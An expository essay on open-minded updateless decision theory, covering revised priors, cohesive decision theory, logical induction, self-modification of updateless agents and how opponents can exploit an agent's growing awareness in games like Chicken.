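More replies came during *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (August 2026), an essay competition on the EA Forum, a site for discussing effective altruism. One entrant recommended a prior on which most choices make little difference. Hearing a speculative argument for a huge effect should barely change this prior if someone would probably have come up with the argument whether or not the effect was real. This deals with the bias, but the entrant defended the prior mainly because it makes decisions possible, which isn't evidence that it is accurate. West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, treated unawareness as a failure to work out what people's existing knowledge implies, and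 argued that they can estimate how much unawareness remains. The judges, who included DiGiovanni and Clifton, said the entries had not changed their minds much.

### Evidence that an updateless agent should ignore

If becoming aware of a hypothesis is evidence, an open-minded updateless agent must decide whether to include that evidence in its revised prior. Including it can leave Alice worse off. She thinks of the crazy type of predictor exactly when the predictor dares, so updating on having thought of it is equivalent to updating on the predictor having dared.

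With a prior of 0.05 for the crazy type, her best policy is to dare throughout, even though only a crazy predictor would then dare. If she treats having thought of the crazy type as evidence for it, she swerves. A normal predictor will then dare too, and she loses the benefit of being updateless.

Evidence about how Alice comes up with hypotheses is different. Suppose she plays a long series of games after time 0 and notices that seeing a car speed towards her makes her overestimate how common reckless drivers are. She had been giving the crazy type a probability of 0.2, and now thinks 0.05 would have been right. This correction doesn't depend on what her present opponent has done, and it would have improved her policy if she had known of it at time 0. However, Macé and colleagues' revised prior leaves out whatever she has observed since time 0, including the observations of herself that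 revealed the bias, so it excludes the correction. On Demski's broader reading, under which an agent may learn which prior is correct, she can make the correction and dare. That seems the better answer, since otherwise she would swerve because of a prior she knows to be distorted. But she can make the correction only if she knows which way her ideas are biased, and DiGiovanni argues that people often don't.

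## Whether the revised prior can be kept apart from ordinary updating

In the game of Chicken, Alice sees the predictor dare and then has to decide what probability she should have assigned, before the game, to the predictor being the crazy type. Macé and colleagues do not count this as conditionalization, but if what she saw affects the probability she chooses, she may still be updating on it.

### Applying fixed principles

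Alice could set this prior by applying fixed principles, such as indifference between hypotheses or a preference for simple ones, to the possibilities she is now aware of. The prior then depends only on what those possibilities are. Under indifference, she assigns the crazy type probability 1/2 whether she learned of it from a dare or from a book, so the dare can't affect the number directly.

What Alice observes can still affect the prior probability by changing which hypotheses she lists. With a car coming at her, she may think of three ways for a predictor to be crazy: it enjoys crashing, it has committed itself to daring, or it has misread her intentions. If she gives these and the normal type equal probability, the crazy types get 3/4 in total. If she thought of nine ways to be crazy, they would get 9/10. Someone who read about such predictors in a book might have listed them as a single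 type. Favouring simple hypotheses reduces this problem, because more specific versions of a hypothesis take longer to describe and so get less weight.

Alice might instead consider what kinds of evolutionary process could have shaped her opponent, which requires facts about the world. She may use the facts she already had, because time 0 is the start of the game, not of her life. Her revised prior should reflect everything she knew then and nothing she has observed since. The dare is clearly something she has observed since. A belief such as "people around here drive recklessly" is harder to classify if she held it vaguely before the game and holds it more firmly now.

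### Cohesive decision theory

The other method starts from credences that do not depend on any evidence. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) uses such credences in a theory for agents who would benefit from binding themselves but can't.

Meacham discusses a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, and being expelled is worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking one more makes her slightly better off, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself, she would take, say, the first hundred pieces and stop.

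Meacham's cohesive decision theory tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. It ranks strategies by

the sum, over every possible world w, of ic(w : S) × iu(w),

where S is a strategy, ic(w : S) is the agent's initial credence in w on the supposition that she follows S, and iu(w) is the value she initially placed on w. The agent need not have made a plan earlier or have the willpower to keep to one. She works out the best strategy when she has to choose, and does what it prescribes for her present situation. The strategy can tell her to respond to what she has learned, but what she has learned does not affect how she ranks strategies.

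The theory depends on what "initial credences" means, and Meacham considers several readings in footnote 34. They could be the first credences the agent ever had, but Meacham finds it arbitrary to use those instead of, say, her last ones. Alice's first credences would also leave out the crazy type, so she would be closed-minded. Meacham prefers to read them as ur-priors, the credences the agent ought to have if she had no evidence. On a related reading, suggested by Dennis Whitcomb, they are the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. The footnote also describes a "global" theory, which uses an objective ur-prior to rank plans that assign a strategy to every possible agent.

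Kollin considers the "third version" in this footnote especially relevant to growing awareness. That phrase could refer to Whitcomb's reading or to the global theory. Either way, Kollin takes an agent's ur-priors to be those it "would or should have had" if it had been more aware, so they change when its awareness grows.

### From ur-priors to a prior at time 0

An ur-prior leaves out more than Alice's revised prior does, because it excludes even what she knew before the game. Several philosophers have proposed a rule that connects the two. Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* surveys versions of this rule, all of which set a person's credences at any time equal to her ur-priors conditional on the evidence she has then. Let up be Alice's ur-prior, C the hypothesis that the predictor is crazy, E₀ everything she knew at the start of the game, and D the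 dare.

| What Alice takes into account | Her probability for the crazy type |
|---|---|
| No evidence at all | up(C) |
| What she knew at time 0 | up(C given E₀) |
| What she knew at time 0, and the dare | up(C given E₀ and D) |

Open-minded Alice ranks her policies by the probability in the middle row, while updateful Alice uses the one in the bottom row. Both have to extend their ur-priors when they think of the crazy type, but only updateful Alice then conditionalizes on the dare, so the two procedures are easy to tell apart on paper.

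The difficulty is in extending the ur-prior. Meacham points out that some versions of the rule don't allow this. If a person's ur-priors are her initial credences, or a single function that has to fit all her credences over time, then a theory she left out at the beginning normally stays out. Meacham favours a version in which they are her "evidential standards", roughly what she finds plausible independently of the evidence. These can change when she learns of a new theory, and the change doesn't imply that she was irrational before.

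But Meacham gives no rule for how evidential standards should change, and suggests that there may not be one. So the account allows Alice's standards to start favoring the crazy type much more just after she has seen a dare. Someone who thinks that each body of evidence justifies only one set of credences can avoid this, because on that view the standards Alice ought to have never change. But they must also say that anyone who learns of a new theory was not fully rational until then.

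### What Alice would have believed

Kollin's phrase "would or should have had" covers two different questions. If Alice asks what she would have believed without the dare, she gets no probability for the crazy type, because she would never have thought of it.

Asking what someone would have believed without the evidence can also mislead when she has already thought of the relevant hypothesis. Meacham takes an example from the philosopher Patrick Maher, about an author who takes the popularity of her books as a sign that they are important. If they had not been popular, she would not have regarded popularity as a sign of importance. What she would have believed in that case is therefore a poor guide to what she now thinks their popularity supports.

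This is a reason to ask what Alice should have believed, judged by her present standards, as the definition of open-minded priors requires. But the example also shows that evidence can shape a person's standards. The author may think popularity matters because she is popular, and Alice may find reckless opponents inherently plausible because one is driving at her.

Sometimes a person can work out her prior from her present credence. If the food inspector thinks her testing kit is 34% likely to be contaminated because its seal is broken, and knows that a broken seal is ten times as likely on a contaminated kit as on a clean one, she can divide the odds by ten to get a prior of about 5%. Alice can't do this. If she was going to dare back, only a crazy predictor would have dared, so after the dare she should be certain that the predictor is crazy. She would be just as certain whether her prior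 had been 0.05 or 0.9, so she can't work out which it was from her present credence.

### How the difference can disappear

After a dare, updateful Alice always swerves, because crashing is worse whichever type she faces. Open-minded Alice swerves only if her revised prior for the crazy type is above 1/10.

According to the collapse objection, this difference may disappear in practice. Suppose Alice would have settled on 0.05 if she hadn't seen the dare, but after seeing it she feels that 0.9 would have been sensible all along. She then swerves, as the updateful agent does. She never conditionalized on the dare, but it still affected her choice by changing which prior seemed sensible to her.

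A much smaller leak would be enough. To go from 0.05 to 0.9, Alice would have to multiply the odds of the crazy type by 171, but to get past 1/10 she only has to multiply them by a little more than two. In the coin game, the agent starts with even odds and should keep paying until its prior for heads exceeds 10/11, so the odds would have to grow tenfold. The agent also knows that the coin is fair, so it can reset its prior to 1/2, whereas Alice has no comparable fact about how common crazy predictors are.

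If the right prior was 0.05, she loses 0.5 on average when a leak makes her swerve. Resolving in advance to dare doesn't help if her prior will still change when the time comes. Cohesive decision theory overlooks a similar problem, because it ranks strategies on the assumption that the agent will follow them. As Meacham acknowledges, it would recommend that an alcoholic go to a bar because going and not drinking is the best strategy, even if she expects to drink. Likewise, daring throughout may rank as Alice's best policy even though a normal predictor foresees that she will abandon it.

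Kokotajlo, who described the commitment race, raised this kind of doubt in the comments on the 2023 post by Macé and colleagues. The "whole reconstructed-prior business" seemed "fishy" to him because it assumes that an agent can discard its empirical evidence and keep everything it has learned by reasoning, and he questioned whether the two are distinct enough for that. A person who has just watched a car speed towards her can't easily tell whether she now takes reckless drivers seriously because of an argument or because of the car.

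One reply was that revising a prior gives others different incentives than updating does, because they gain only by making the agent aware of things it would have wanted to be aware of from the start. This works only if no ordinary evidence leaks into the revised prior. If the dare itself raises Alice's prior from 0.05 to 0.9, a normal predictor gains by daring her, even though a fully aware Alice would have planned to stand firm.

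A revised prior can avoid a leak if the agent applies a written formula to a fixed list of hypotheses, because the agent will then get the same answer whatever it has seen. The objection is strongest when the agent relies on judgement, as Alice does if she has no formula she trusts.

### Changing one's mind about the prior

An agent may also be unsure which prior it should have had. For such agents, Meacham has a second version of cohesive decision theory that averages over the candidate priors, weighting each by the agent's current credence that it is the right one. These weights may reflect recent observations, so evidence can affect the ranking of strategies even if none of the candidate priors incorporates it.

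Suppose Alice is 90% confident that she should have given the crazy type a prior probability of 0.05, and 10% confident that she should have given it 0.3. The average is 0.075, so she dares. But suppose she treats her opponent's dare as evidence about which prior was right, though not about which type her present opponent is. The dare was more likely under 0.3, so her confidence in 0.05 falls to 60% and her confidence in 0.3 rises to 40%. The average is now 0.15, so she swerves.

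Whether this is a mistake depends on what the candidates represent. If they are estimates of how common crazy predictors are, the dare is evidence about which is more accurate. But if they are claims about what she ought to have believed before the game, the dare is irrelevant, because later events don't change what she ought to have believed then. An open-minded agent has to distinguish the two. In the comments on Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Soto objected that changing one's prior after noticing which world one is in is "just not being updateless".

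An agent can also change its prior by reflecting on the principles for setting priors, and the original proposal was meant to allow this. If that reflection showed that there was an objectively correct prior, the agent could adopt it.

Forbidding such revisions would be unreasonable, since an agent may have started with bad principles. But they make leaks harder to detect. Suppose Alice sees the dare, decides that her principles were too trusting of other drivers, and adopts ones that give the crazy type 0.9. Her reasons may be good ones that she would have accepted at any time. She may also have looked for them, or found them convincing, only because of the dare.

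### What a test for leakage would require

A tester would need to compare the prior Alice sets after the dare with the one she would set if she had the same awareness but had not seen the dare. If Alice were a computer program, the tester could in principle run two copies with the same principles and starting knowledge, let one see the predictor dare, and tell the other about crazy predictors before either car moves. If the first copy sets a prior of 0.9 and the second 0.05, the first has probably used the dare as evidence in setting its prior. Alice's game doesn't provide this comparison, because only a dare makes her think of the crazy type.

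The two copies would also need identical lists of hypotheses. Otherwise one copy might give the crazy types more weight only because it had split them into more hypotheses.

A tester who watched only what the copies do would miss many leaks, because Alice swerves whether her prior is 0.2 or 0.9. The tester could get around this by varying how bad a crash is for Alice. If she loses 1 by swerving and L by crashing, she should swerve after a dare only if her prior for the crazy type is above 1/L.

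| Cost of a crash to Alice | Prior of 0.05 | Prior of 0.2 | Prior of 0.9 | Updateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Dares | Swerves | Swerves | Swerves |
| 2 | Dares | Dares | Swerves | Swerves |
| 1.05 | Dares | Dares | Dares | Swerves |

So even with a prior of 0.9, Alice isn't quite the same as an updateful agent. The two behave alike when a crash is ten times as bad as swerving, but differ when it is only slightly worse.

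The tester could also check how Alice responds to later opponents. Once she knows about crazy predictors, another dare adds nothing to her list, so it should leave her revised prior unchanged. If her prior on crazy predictors rises with each new dare, she is updating. Kokotajlo made a similar point, that an agent will revise its prior only in response to behaviour the prior didn't already allow for. Kokotajlo thought this might make the prior harder for others to influence, but wanted to see in detail how much it would help.

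A difference between the two copies would not always be a fault. The first copy might have learned from experience that it tends to underestimate reckless drivers, and on Demski's broader reading of open-mindedness it is allowed to correct for that. The tester would have to decide beforehand which observations the revised prior is allowed to reflect. Macé and colleagues' informal definition doesn't list them. Instead, the agent judges by its own current standards, which the dare may already have changed.

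## Unawareness as a limit on reasoning and computation

A chess player who knows every rule can still miss a checkmate in two moves. The checkmate follows from the rules and the position, so she would find it if she thought for long enough. A casual player who has never heard of *en passant* could not discover that the rule exists just by thinking, though she might imagine it as a rule that chess could have had. West's 2026 essay treated unawareness in general as a failure to work out what one's knowledge implies, as with the missed checkmate. If that is right, a theory of reasoning with limited computing power would also be a theory of unawareness.

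### Knowing everything that follows

Ordinary probability theory doesn't even allow for the missed checkmate. It assumes that agents are logically omniscient, meaning they know every consequence of what they believe. If A implies B, an agent must consider B at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If true, the claim is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

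*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) distinguishes the form of logical omniscience about implication from another form, in which an agent that knows a sentence also knows every sentence equivalent to it. For example, "the rent will go up" is equivalent to "the rent will go up, and interest rates will either rise or not". By this rule, a tenant who knows that her rent will go up also knows something about interest rates, even if she has never heard of them.

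No computer could be logically omniscient about arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no computable function can obey the laws of probability and give every theorem of arithmetic a probability of 1. If a program could calculate such probabilities, it could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and add each one, or its negation, to a list, always keeping the probability of the list so far above zero. The finished list would be consistent and would settle every question in arithmetic, but Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a list. At best, a procedure can give answers that eventually settle on the right probabilities, without ever indicating how close they are.

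Philosophers had already looked for weaker requirements. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed that an implication should constrain an agent's probabilities only once the agent knows of it. In 1983 Daniel Garber added sentences of the form "A implies B" to the agent's language and let the agent be uncertain about them. An agent that learns both A and "A implies B" must still be sure of B. On Garber's account, Mercury's orbit could support general relativity because physicists had newly learned that the theory implied it. The economist Barton Lipman later modelled agents who consider logically impossible states of the world, such as one in which a bet pays different amounts under two equivalent descriptions.

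All of these agents have already thought of the sentences in question. Hacking's and Garber's agents may not know that A implies B, and Lipman's may treat two descriptions of the same thing as different.

### What more thought can supply

An agent must be aware of the sentence "the trillionth digit of pi is even" to bet on it, decide whether the answer is worth computing, or adopt a policy that covers both answers. If it is aware of the sentence but hasn't computed the digit, it can do all of these, much as it could with a sentence about tomorrow's weather.

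Alice, the driver in the game of Chicken, had every concept she needed before the game began. She knew what a predictor was and what it meant to dare, so she could have combined the two and imagined a predictor that dares whatever she does, without observing anything. Her oversight was a failure of reasoning, because more thought could have corrected it. It was also unawareness, because she couldn't plan for a possibility she hadn't thought of.

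Sometimes an agent seems to lack the concepts as well. A biologist in 1900 could hardly have asked which stretch of DNA codes for a given protein. But someone could have described that possibility at enormous length in terms of atoms, so whether she lacked the concept or had only failed to assemble it depends on how rich a language we assume she had. With a rich enough language, nearly all unawareness becomes a failure to assemble sentences. This is still quite different from not having computed a digit of pi, because there is a known procedure for computing the digit, whereas the only sure way to find an overlooked hypothesis is to go through everything the language can express.

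### A market in unproved sentences

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in which a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so the share's price serves as the sentence's probability. As trading goes on, a slow process proves one theorem after another. The traders are programs whose strategies a computer can generate fairly quickly (in polynomial time). Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm for setting prices that satisfy this criterion.

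Suppose a simple program generates one theorem a day, each of which will take years to prove, and the market keeps pricing them at 90 cents. A trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect a 10-cent profit and repeat this forever. The criterion rules out such unlimited profit, so the prices must rise towards $1 long before the proofs arrive. Similarly, if no trader can predict the distant digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents. Otherwise a trader could profit by always buying or always selling. The traders don't need to understand the sentences. If a sentence and its double negation have different prices, a trader can exploit the difference without knowing what either is about.

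Each day, the algorithm has a finite list of sentences with prices, and every unlisted sentence has a price of 0. The list grows from day to day. The algorithm can raise a price from 0 because it calculates new prices each day instead of conditionalizing the old ones. The tenant who assigned probability 0 to a sale could never raise it by conditionalization. Any sentence that the axioms don't refute ends up with a price above 0.

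An unlisted sentence models Alice's oversight well, because she had the means to form the hypothesis but had not yet done so. The model does not cover an agent whose language is too poor to express a hypothesis, since the language is fixed from the start. Nor does it explain how anyone comes up with a good hypothesis. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the algorithm "invents" theories only by brute force, trying every quick method of detecting patterns.

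The prices become fully coherent only in the limit, and there is no way to compute how long they will take to come close. This fits the result of Mercier and colleagues, which rules out a coherent prior that a computer can calculate but allows one that it can approach.

### A digit of pi

In the version of the coin game that uses the trillionth digit of pi, suppose the being asks for $100 if the digit is odd and may pay $1,000 if it is even. When the being explains the game, the agent runs a fast program and finds that the digit is odd, so it thinks of the question and learns the answer at the same moment. This also happens in a case that Clifton raises in the comments on the post by Macé and colleagues.

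Let q be the probability the agent should have assigned to "even" at time 0. Paying is worth $1,000 × q − $100 × (1 − q), so it is better than refusing if q is above 1/11. But q depends on how much reasoning the agent imagines having done by time 0.

| Reasoning the agent imagines having done | q | Value of paying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none, so q is a wild guess | 0.03, for example | −$67 | Refuse |
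| Enough to see that the digits look random | 0.5 | $450 | Pay |
| Enough to compute the digit | 0 | −$100 | Refuse |

It is clear enough what prior a more aware agent should have had about a coin toss at time 0, because thinking of the toss doesn't reveal how it landed. But the agent can both think of the question about the digit and work out the answer without observing anything about the world, and the calculation would have given the same result at time 0.

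The middle row looks right when the game depends on the trillionth digit. But nobody would pay if the game depended on whether 7 is even, and no accepted rule determines how hard a calculation must be before the agent should ignore its result.

Many claims also have no obvious frequency from which to estimate their probability. Suppose the being asks for $100 if Fermat's last theorem is true. Before mathematicians proved the theorem in 1994, an agent would have had to judge whether the chance that it was false was above 1/11. Someone who compared it with other famous conjectures might give a different answer from someone who compared it with other equations that seemed to have no solutions. The agent must also consider what the being would do if the theorem were false, though we now know that it can't be. Garrabrant and colleagues can't guarantee that their algorithm gives sensible answers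 to such questions.

Nobody has found a logical prior that satisfies everyone, partly because some attractive requirements conflict. Two of these are that a reasoner should not rule out anything it hasn't refuted, and that it should become certain of a general law as it checks all the cases. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a proof by Will Sawin and Demski that no computable procedure can approach a prior that meets both requirements and is even weakly coherent. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm does not meet the requirement about general laws.

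An agent might rely less on its early guesses if it could use some of its later reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, show when this works for ordinary evidence. In their example, the being tosses a coin of unknown bias several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. It asks the agent for $10 on heads, and may pay the agent $100 on tails. If the being's payment depends on what the agent would do after seeing the same demonstration, the agent should estimate the bias from the demonstration and refuse only if heads seems more than 10/11 likely. But if the being averages over every demonstration the agent might have seen, the agent should always pay, because being willing to pay after any given demonstration adds $50 in expected winnings and at most $10 in expected cost, both weighted by that demonstration's probability.

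So the agent can safely use the demonstration when the being takes it as given in making its prediction. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its own calculations the same way, using them unless it has a good reason not to. They don't yet know how to do this, in part because it is unclear what counts as an observation when beliefs change through thought alone.

### Racing to stop thinking

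Kokotajlo suspected that open-mindedness would move the commitment race into the agents' reasoning rather than end it. In the comments on the 2023 post, Kokotajlo argued that agents have to build up hypotheses and better priors gradually, so even agents that never update on what they observe can gain an advantage by committing before they think further. *The Commitment Races problem* had already pointed out that agents who aren't logically omniscient must decide how long to think about game theory, and about what other programs will do, before they commit.

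Suppose two programs must divide $100, and each has the other's code from the start. One computes for a second and commits to demanding $80. The other computes for an hour, predicts this demand, and finds that it can either accept $20 or get nothing. The second program has observed nothing new, but its extra computation has left it in the same position as a driver in a game of Chicken who sees her opponent throw out the steering wheel. If it had quickly committed to insisting on half, its opponent might have predicted this and demanded less.

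The slower program could also be updateless about its calculation. It would then need the probability x that it should have assigned, before calculating, to its opponent being a program that gives way to a firm one. Insisting on half is worth $50 × x and accepting $20 is worth $20, so it should insist if x is above 0.4. But x is a prior for a logical fact, so the program has the same difficulty as the agent with the digit of pi.

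As Clifton replied, every decision theory that relies on logical priors shares this difficulty. Kokotajlo found it plausible that being updateless about observations alone would at least make the race less severe.

Open-mindedness makes this problem come up more often, though Clifton is right that it did not create it. An updateful agent that has computed the digit uses the answer. A closed-minded agent needs logical priors only for the claims it had thought of at time 0. An open-minded agent needs a new prior whenever it thinks of a relevant mathematical claim, even if it has already settled the claim.

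### Whether an updateless agent would keep its own design

An agent that can rewrite its own program might decide to stop being updateless. Demski and colleagues say that a design "tiles" if an agent with that design has no motivation to change it. In 2024 Demski said that nobody had proved that an updateless agent would want to stay as it was. *Understanding Trust* now proves that it would, under certain assumptions.

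Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes fairness, meaning that the agent's results depend only on how it behaves, not on how it decides. For every policy under which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without rewriting, because the agent can do what its rewritten version would have done. By fairness, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

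Realistic agents can't settle every future action in one calculation, so Demski and colleagues also study an agent that chooses only its response to the present situation. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone has it press a red or green button in each of two rounds, and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for pressing one of each. If it expects to press red in the other round, it will press red in this one. It would therefore earn more by becoming an agent that plans both rounds together.

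Demski and colleagues prove that this agent has no reason to rewrite itself if its situation contains no such traps. In another theorem, the agent knows its own decision rule but not which actions the rule will recommend later. This is closer to real reasoning, but the theorem allows each rewrite to change only one response. It also requires the agent to expect at least as good a result from its later choice as it would if it already knew what that choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

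None of these theorems allows for growing awareness, because the possible observations, the available actions and the prior stay the same throughout. They also exclude the three conditions under which Macé and colleagues thought an open-minded agent might want to bind itself. Thinking uses no resources, the agent's prior and values never change, and, under the fairness assumption, others cannot respond differently to open-minded and closed-minded agents that behave alike. Suppose Alice, at time 0, has thought only of the normal predictor but suspects that she will later change her mind and swerve. By her current prior, she would lose 1 if she swerved, so she would want to rewrite herself to prevent it. These theorems cannot address whether she should trust the prior she will have later.

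Demski and colleagues hope to extend their results to agents that reason by logical induction. Such an updateless agent would need to plan for its own later beliefs, but a sentence describing tomorrow's whole list of prices is far longer than any sentence on today's list. Sam Eisenstat has proposed assigning probabilities to these long sentences so that each day's change in prices amounts to conditionalizing on the sentence that describes the new list. Within a fixed language, thinking of a new sentence would then be ordinary learning. But Eisenstat's conditions still allow an agent to be certain that its prices will never change. Any change would then have probability zero, so the agent could not conditionalize on it. Demski and colleagues suggest further conditions that might lead to a theorem for such agents, but have not yet proved one.

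## Opponents who raise an agent's awareness on purpose

Anyone who would gain from a change in an open-minded agent's policy has a reason to look for an idea that would cause it. In the game of Chicken, the normal predictor only has to dare to give Alice such an idea. It foresees that she will then think of the crazy type, which dares whatever she does, and will therefore swerve. She gets −1, but would have got 0 if the idea had never occurred to her.

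### What counts as exploitation

Macé and colleagues call an agent awareness-growth exploitable if its way of choosing policies allows this in some decision problem, for some prior and some type of adversary. Two conditions must hold:

- The adversary's best policy makes the agent aware of something new.
- Against this adversary, the policy that the agent now considers best has a strictly lower expected utility than the one it considered best before.

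The agent calculates both expected utilities with its new, more aware beliefs.

Suppose Alice's revised prior p that the predictor is the crazy type is 0.2. Against the normal predictor, her old policy of daring throughout earns 0 and her new one earns −1, so the normal predictor exploits her. The crazy predictor gives her the same idea in the same way but does not exploit her, because against it her old policy earns −10 and her new one earns −1.

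The definition considers one type of adversary at a time, but an updateless agent ranks its policies by their average payoff over all types. Alice loses 1 by swerving in the 80% of cases where the predictor is normal, but the crashes she avoids in the other 20% more than make up for this. Swerving is therefore still the best policy by her revised prior, even though most of her opponents exploit her.

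### Refusing to give way

A closed-minded agent is never exploitable in this sense, because new ideas don't change its policy. EA-OMU, one version of open-mindedness, always does what is best by the revised prior. UE-OMU, the unexploitable version, follows the same policies as EA-OMU unless revising its policy would make it exploitable. In that case it is closed-minded and accepts only the policies it accepted before its awareness grew. For example, a tenant who realizes that her flat might be sold can change her plans under either version, as long as no adversary profits from her having the idea.

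In Chicken, Alice must dare throughout under UE-OMU. If p is 0.2, daring is worth −2 and swerving −1, so she must follow a policy she considers worse. She must dare even if p is 0.99, when daring is worth −9.9. The normal predictor swerves when it faces an Alice who follows this policy, so she thinks of the crazy type only when she meets one, and then she always crashes.

No rule can be both unexploitable and optimal from time 0 in every case. If p is above 1/10, optimality requires Alice to swerve once she is aware of the crazy type, but unexploitability requires her to dare. Macé and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which an adversary can show the agent something that changes its mind in the adversary's favour. Changing its mind hurts the agent in the worlds where the adversary does this, but is best on average over all the worlds the agent considers possible.

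Macé and colleagues consider only policies that fix each move in advance. Alice could sometimes escape the conflict by randomizing her move, if the predictor's payoffs mirror hers and it can foresee her odds but not the outcome. If she dares back with a probability just over 10%, the normal predictor expects to lose slightly more than 1 by daring, so it swerves. Against the crazy type she gets about −1.9 on average, so when p is 0.2 this policy is worth about −0.38, which is better than either of her other policies. The normal predictor can also no longer exploit her. But once p is above about 53%, always swerving after a dare is better, and the conflict returns. If the predictor can foresee the outcome too, it will dare exactly when she will swerve, so randomizing gains her nothing.

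### Which version is better

Macé and colleagues prefer EA-OMU and think that UE-OMU "unduly privileges avoiding exploitation". If Alice endorses her revised prior and refuses to follow policies that are worse by that prior, she has to accept that some opponents will exploit her.

UE-OMU also makes her choice depend on where she got an idea. Suppose she had read about crazy drivers in a book just before the game. A dare would then add nothing to her awareness, so it could not exploit her in the sense defined above. She would swerve, and a normal predictor would dare and beat her anyway. If she had got the idea from the predictor instead, she would dare, even with the same beliefs and opponents.

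One argument for UE-OMU is that an agent known to give way attracts more challenges. Suppose ten drivers challenge Alice each year whatever she does, and two of them are crazy. She loses 20 a year by standing firm and 10 by giving way. But if her reputation for giving way attracts another 15 normal drivers, she loses 25 by giving way. This is a good reason to stand firm, but an EA-OMU agent that thinks of it can act on it too, because it ranks policies by everything that would happen if it followed them.

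A better argument is that she may have little reason to trust her revised prior. She set it in a hurry, after an opponent had influenced what she would think about. If the right value of p was 0.01, she loses 1 by giving way and would have lost only 0.1 on average by standing firm. UE-OMU protects her from this mistake because in Chicken it makes her stand firm whatever p is. For the same reason, she crashes when nearly all predictors really are crazy. Distrusting an idea because of who supplied it seems reasonable, but UE-OMU makes her disregard the idea altogether.

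### Crazy strategies

Kokotajlo raised a broader worry in the comments on the post by Macé and colleagues. An agent that sees behaviour it hadn't thought possible will revise its prior to include it, perhaps with a substantial probability. Others can exploit this by committing to "crazy" strategies that punish anyone who doesn't comply. Once their targets have revised their priors, complying looks like the best policy from time 0. Agents would therefore hurry to make such commitments, which Kokotajlo called "literally the commitment races problem".

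Clifton recognized this as the exploitability the post had discussed, and asked why it was objectionable. If the agent had known from the start that crazy opponents were possible, it would have wanted to swerve, and normal opponents would have exploited that too, so it is no worse off than a fully aware agent.

Kokotajlo asked how this differed from ordinary exploitability, where someone learns that you give in to threats, so they threaten you and you give in. Even then, you would have wanted to give in if you had known from the start that the threat was coming. Clifton answered that the comparison was with an agent that had known such opponents were possible, not with one that had been sure of meeting one. An agent that is sure of the threat always gives in, while open-minded Alice gives in only if p is above 1/10. Clifton also asked whether Kokotajlo thought agents should never swerve,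 however likely crazy opponents were.

Clifton's distinction leaves open whom Alice should count as crazy. Suppose 5% of predictors would dare in any case, and another 25% have bound themselves to dare because they foresaw that she would swerve. If she counts both groups as crazy, p is 0.3 and she swerves. But the crazy type is defined as daring whatever her policy is, and the second group would not have bound themselves if her policy had been to dare. Leaving them out makes p 0.05, and she should dare. An agent that evaluates its policies correctly from time 0 therefore gives opponents no reason to bind themselves to dare just because they foresee that it will swerve.

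This defence fails against opponents who bind themselves without looking at Alice's policy, perhaps because most drivers they have met gave way. They would dare whatever her policy was, so she has to count them. If they make up more than a tenth of all predictors, agents like Alice will yield to them, which rewards binding oneself blindly. If they make up less, such agents drive on and the blind ones crash. Open-mindedness could therefore discourage or encourage crazy commitments, depending on how common they already are.

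### What an opponent leaves out

Clifton also held that others can gain only by telling an open-minded agent what it would have wanted to know from the start. This would be reassuring if opponents told Alice everything relevant, but they can choose what to tell her.

Bluffers dare at first but swerve at the last moment if Alice doesn't. Suppose a fully aware Alice would assign priors of 0.32 to the normal type, 0.08 to the crazy type and 0.6 to bluffers. The last column of the table gives the value of her policy under these priors.

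| Types Alice has thought of | Her prior for the crazy type | After a dare, she | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | Dares | −0.8 |
| Normal and crazy | 0.2 | Swerves | −1 |
| Normal, crazy and bluffers | 0.08 | Dares | −0.8 |

Hearing about the crazy type leaves her worse off unless she also hears about bluffers. A normal predictor that dares makes her aware of the crazy type and has no reason to make her aware of bluffers. At time 0 she would have wanted to know about both types or neither.

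Selective disclosure also weakens the argument for deferring to a more aware self. Clifton argued that it would be arbitrary to expect harm from staying open-minded without specific reasons to. But if an opponent chose which idea to disclose to Alice, she has a specific reason to suspect that whatever she still hasn't thought of would favour daring.

An opponent can also suggest misleading hypotheses. These do little harm if Alice gives them appropriate priors, so the opponent will look for ones she is likely to overrate. If she follows the principle of indifference, she will assign the crazy type a probability of 1/2 once the opponent mentions it, even if only 1% of predictors are crazy.

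Even an improbable story can change her choice if the stakes are high enough. Suppose her opponent hints that some crazy drivers carry explosives, so that she would lose 10,000 in a crash. If she gives this a prior of 1 in 2,000, it adds 5 to her expected loss from daring, which is enough to make her swerve. Her opponent won't mention equally improbable stories that might make swerving disastrous.

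Alice could adopt a policy of disregarding ideas from anyone who stands to gain from them, and she could judge this policy from time 0 like any other. It would protect her against hints and stories, but it is less useful against the dare itself, because a crazy predictor gives her the idea in the same way as a normal one.

### Sellers who keep quiet

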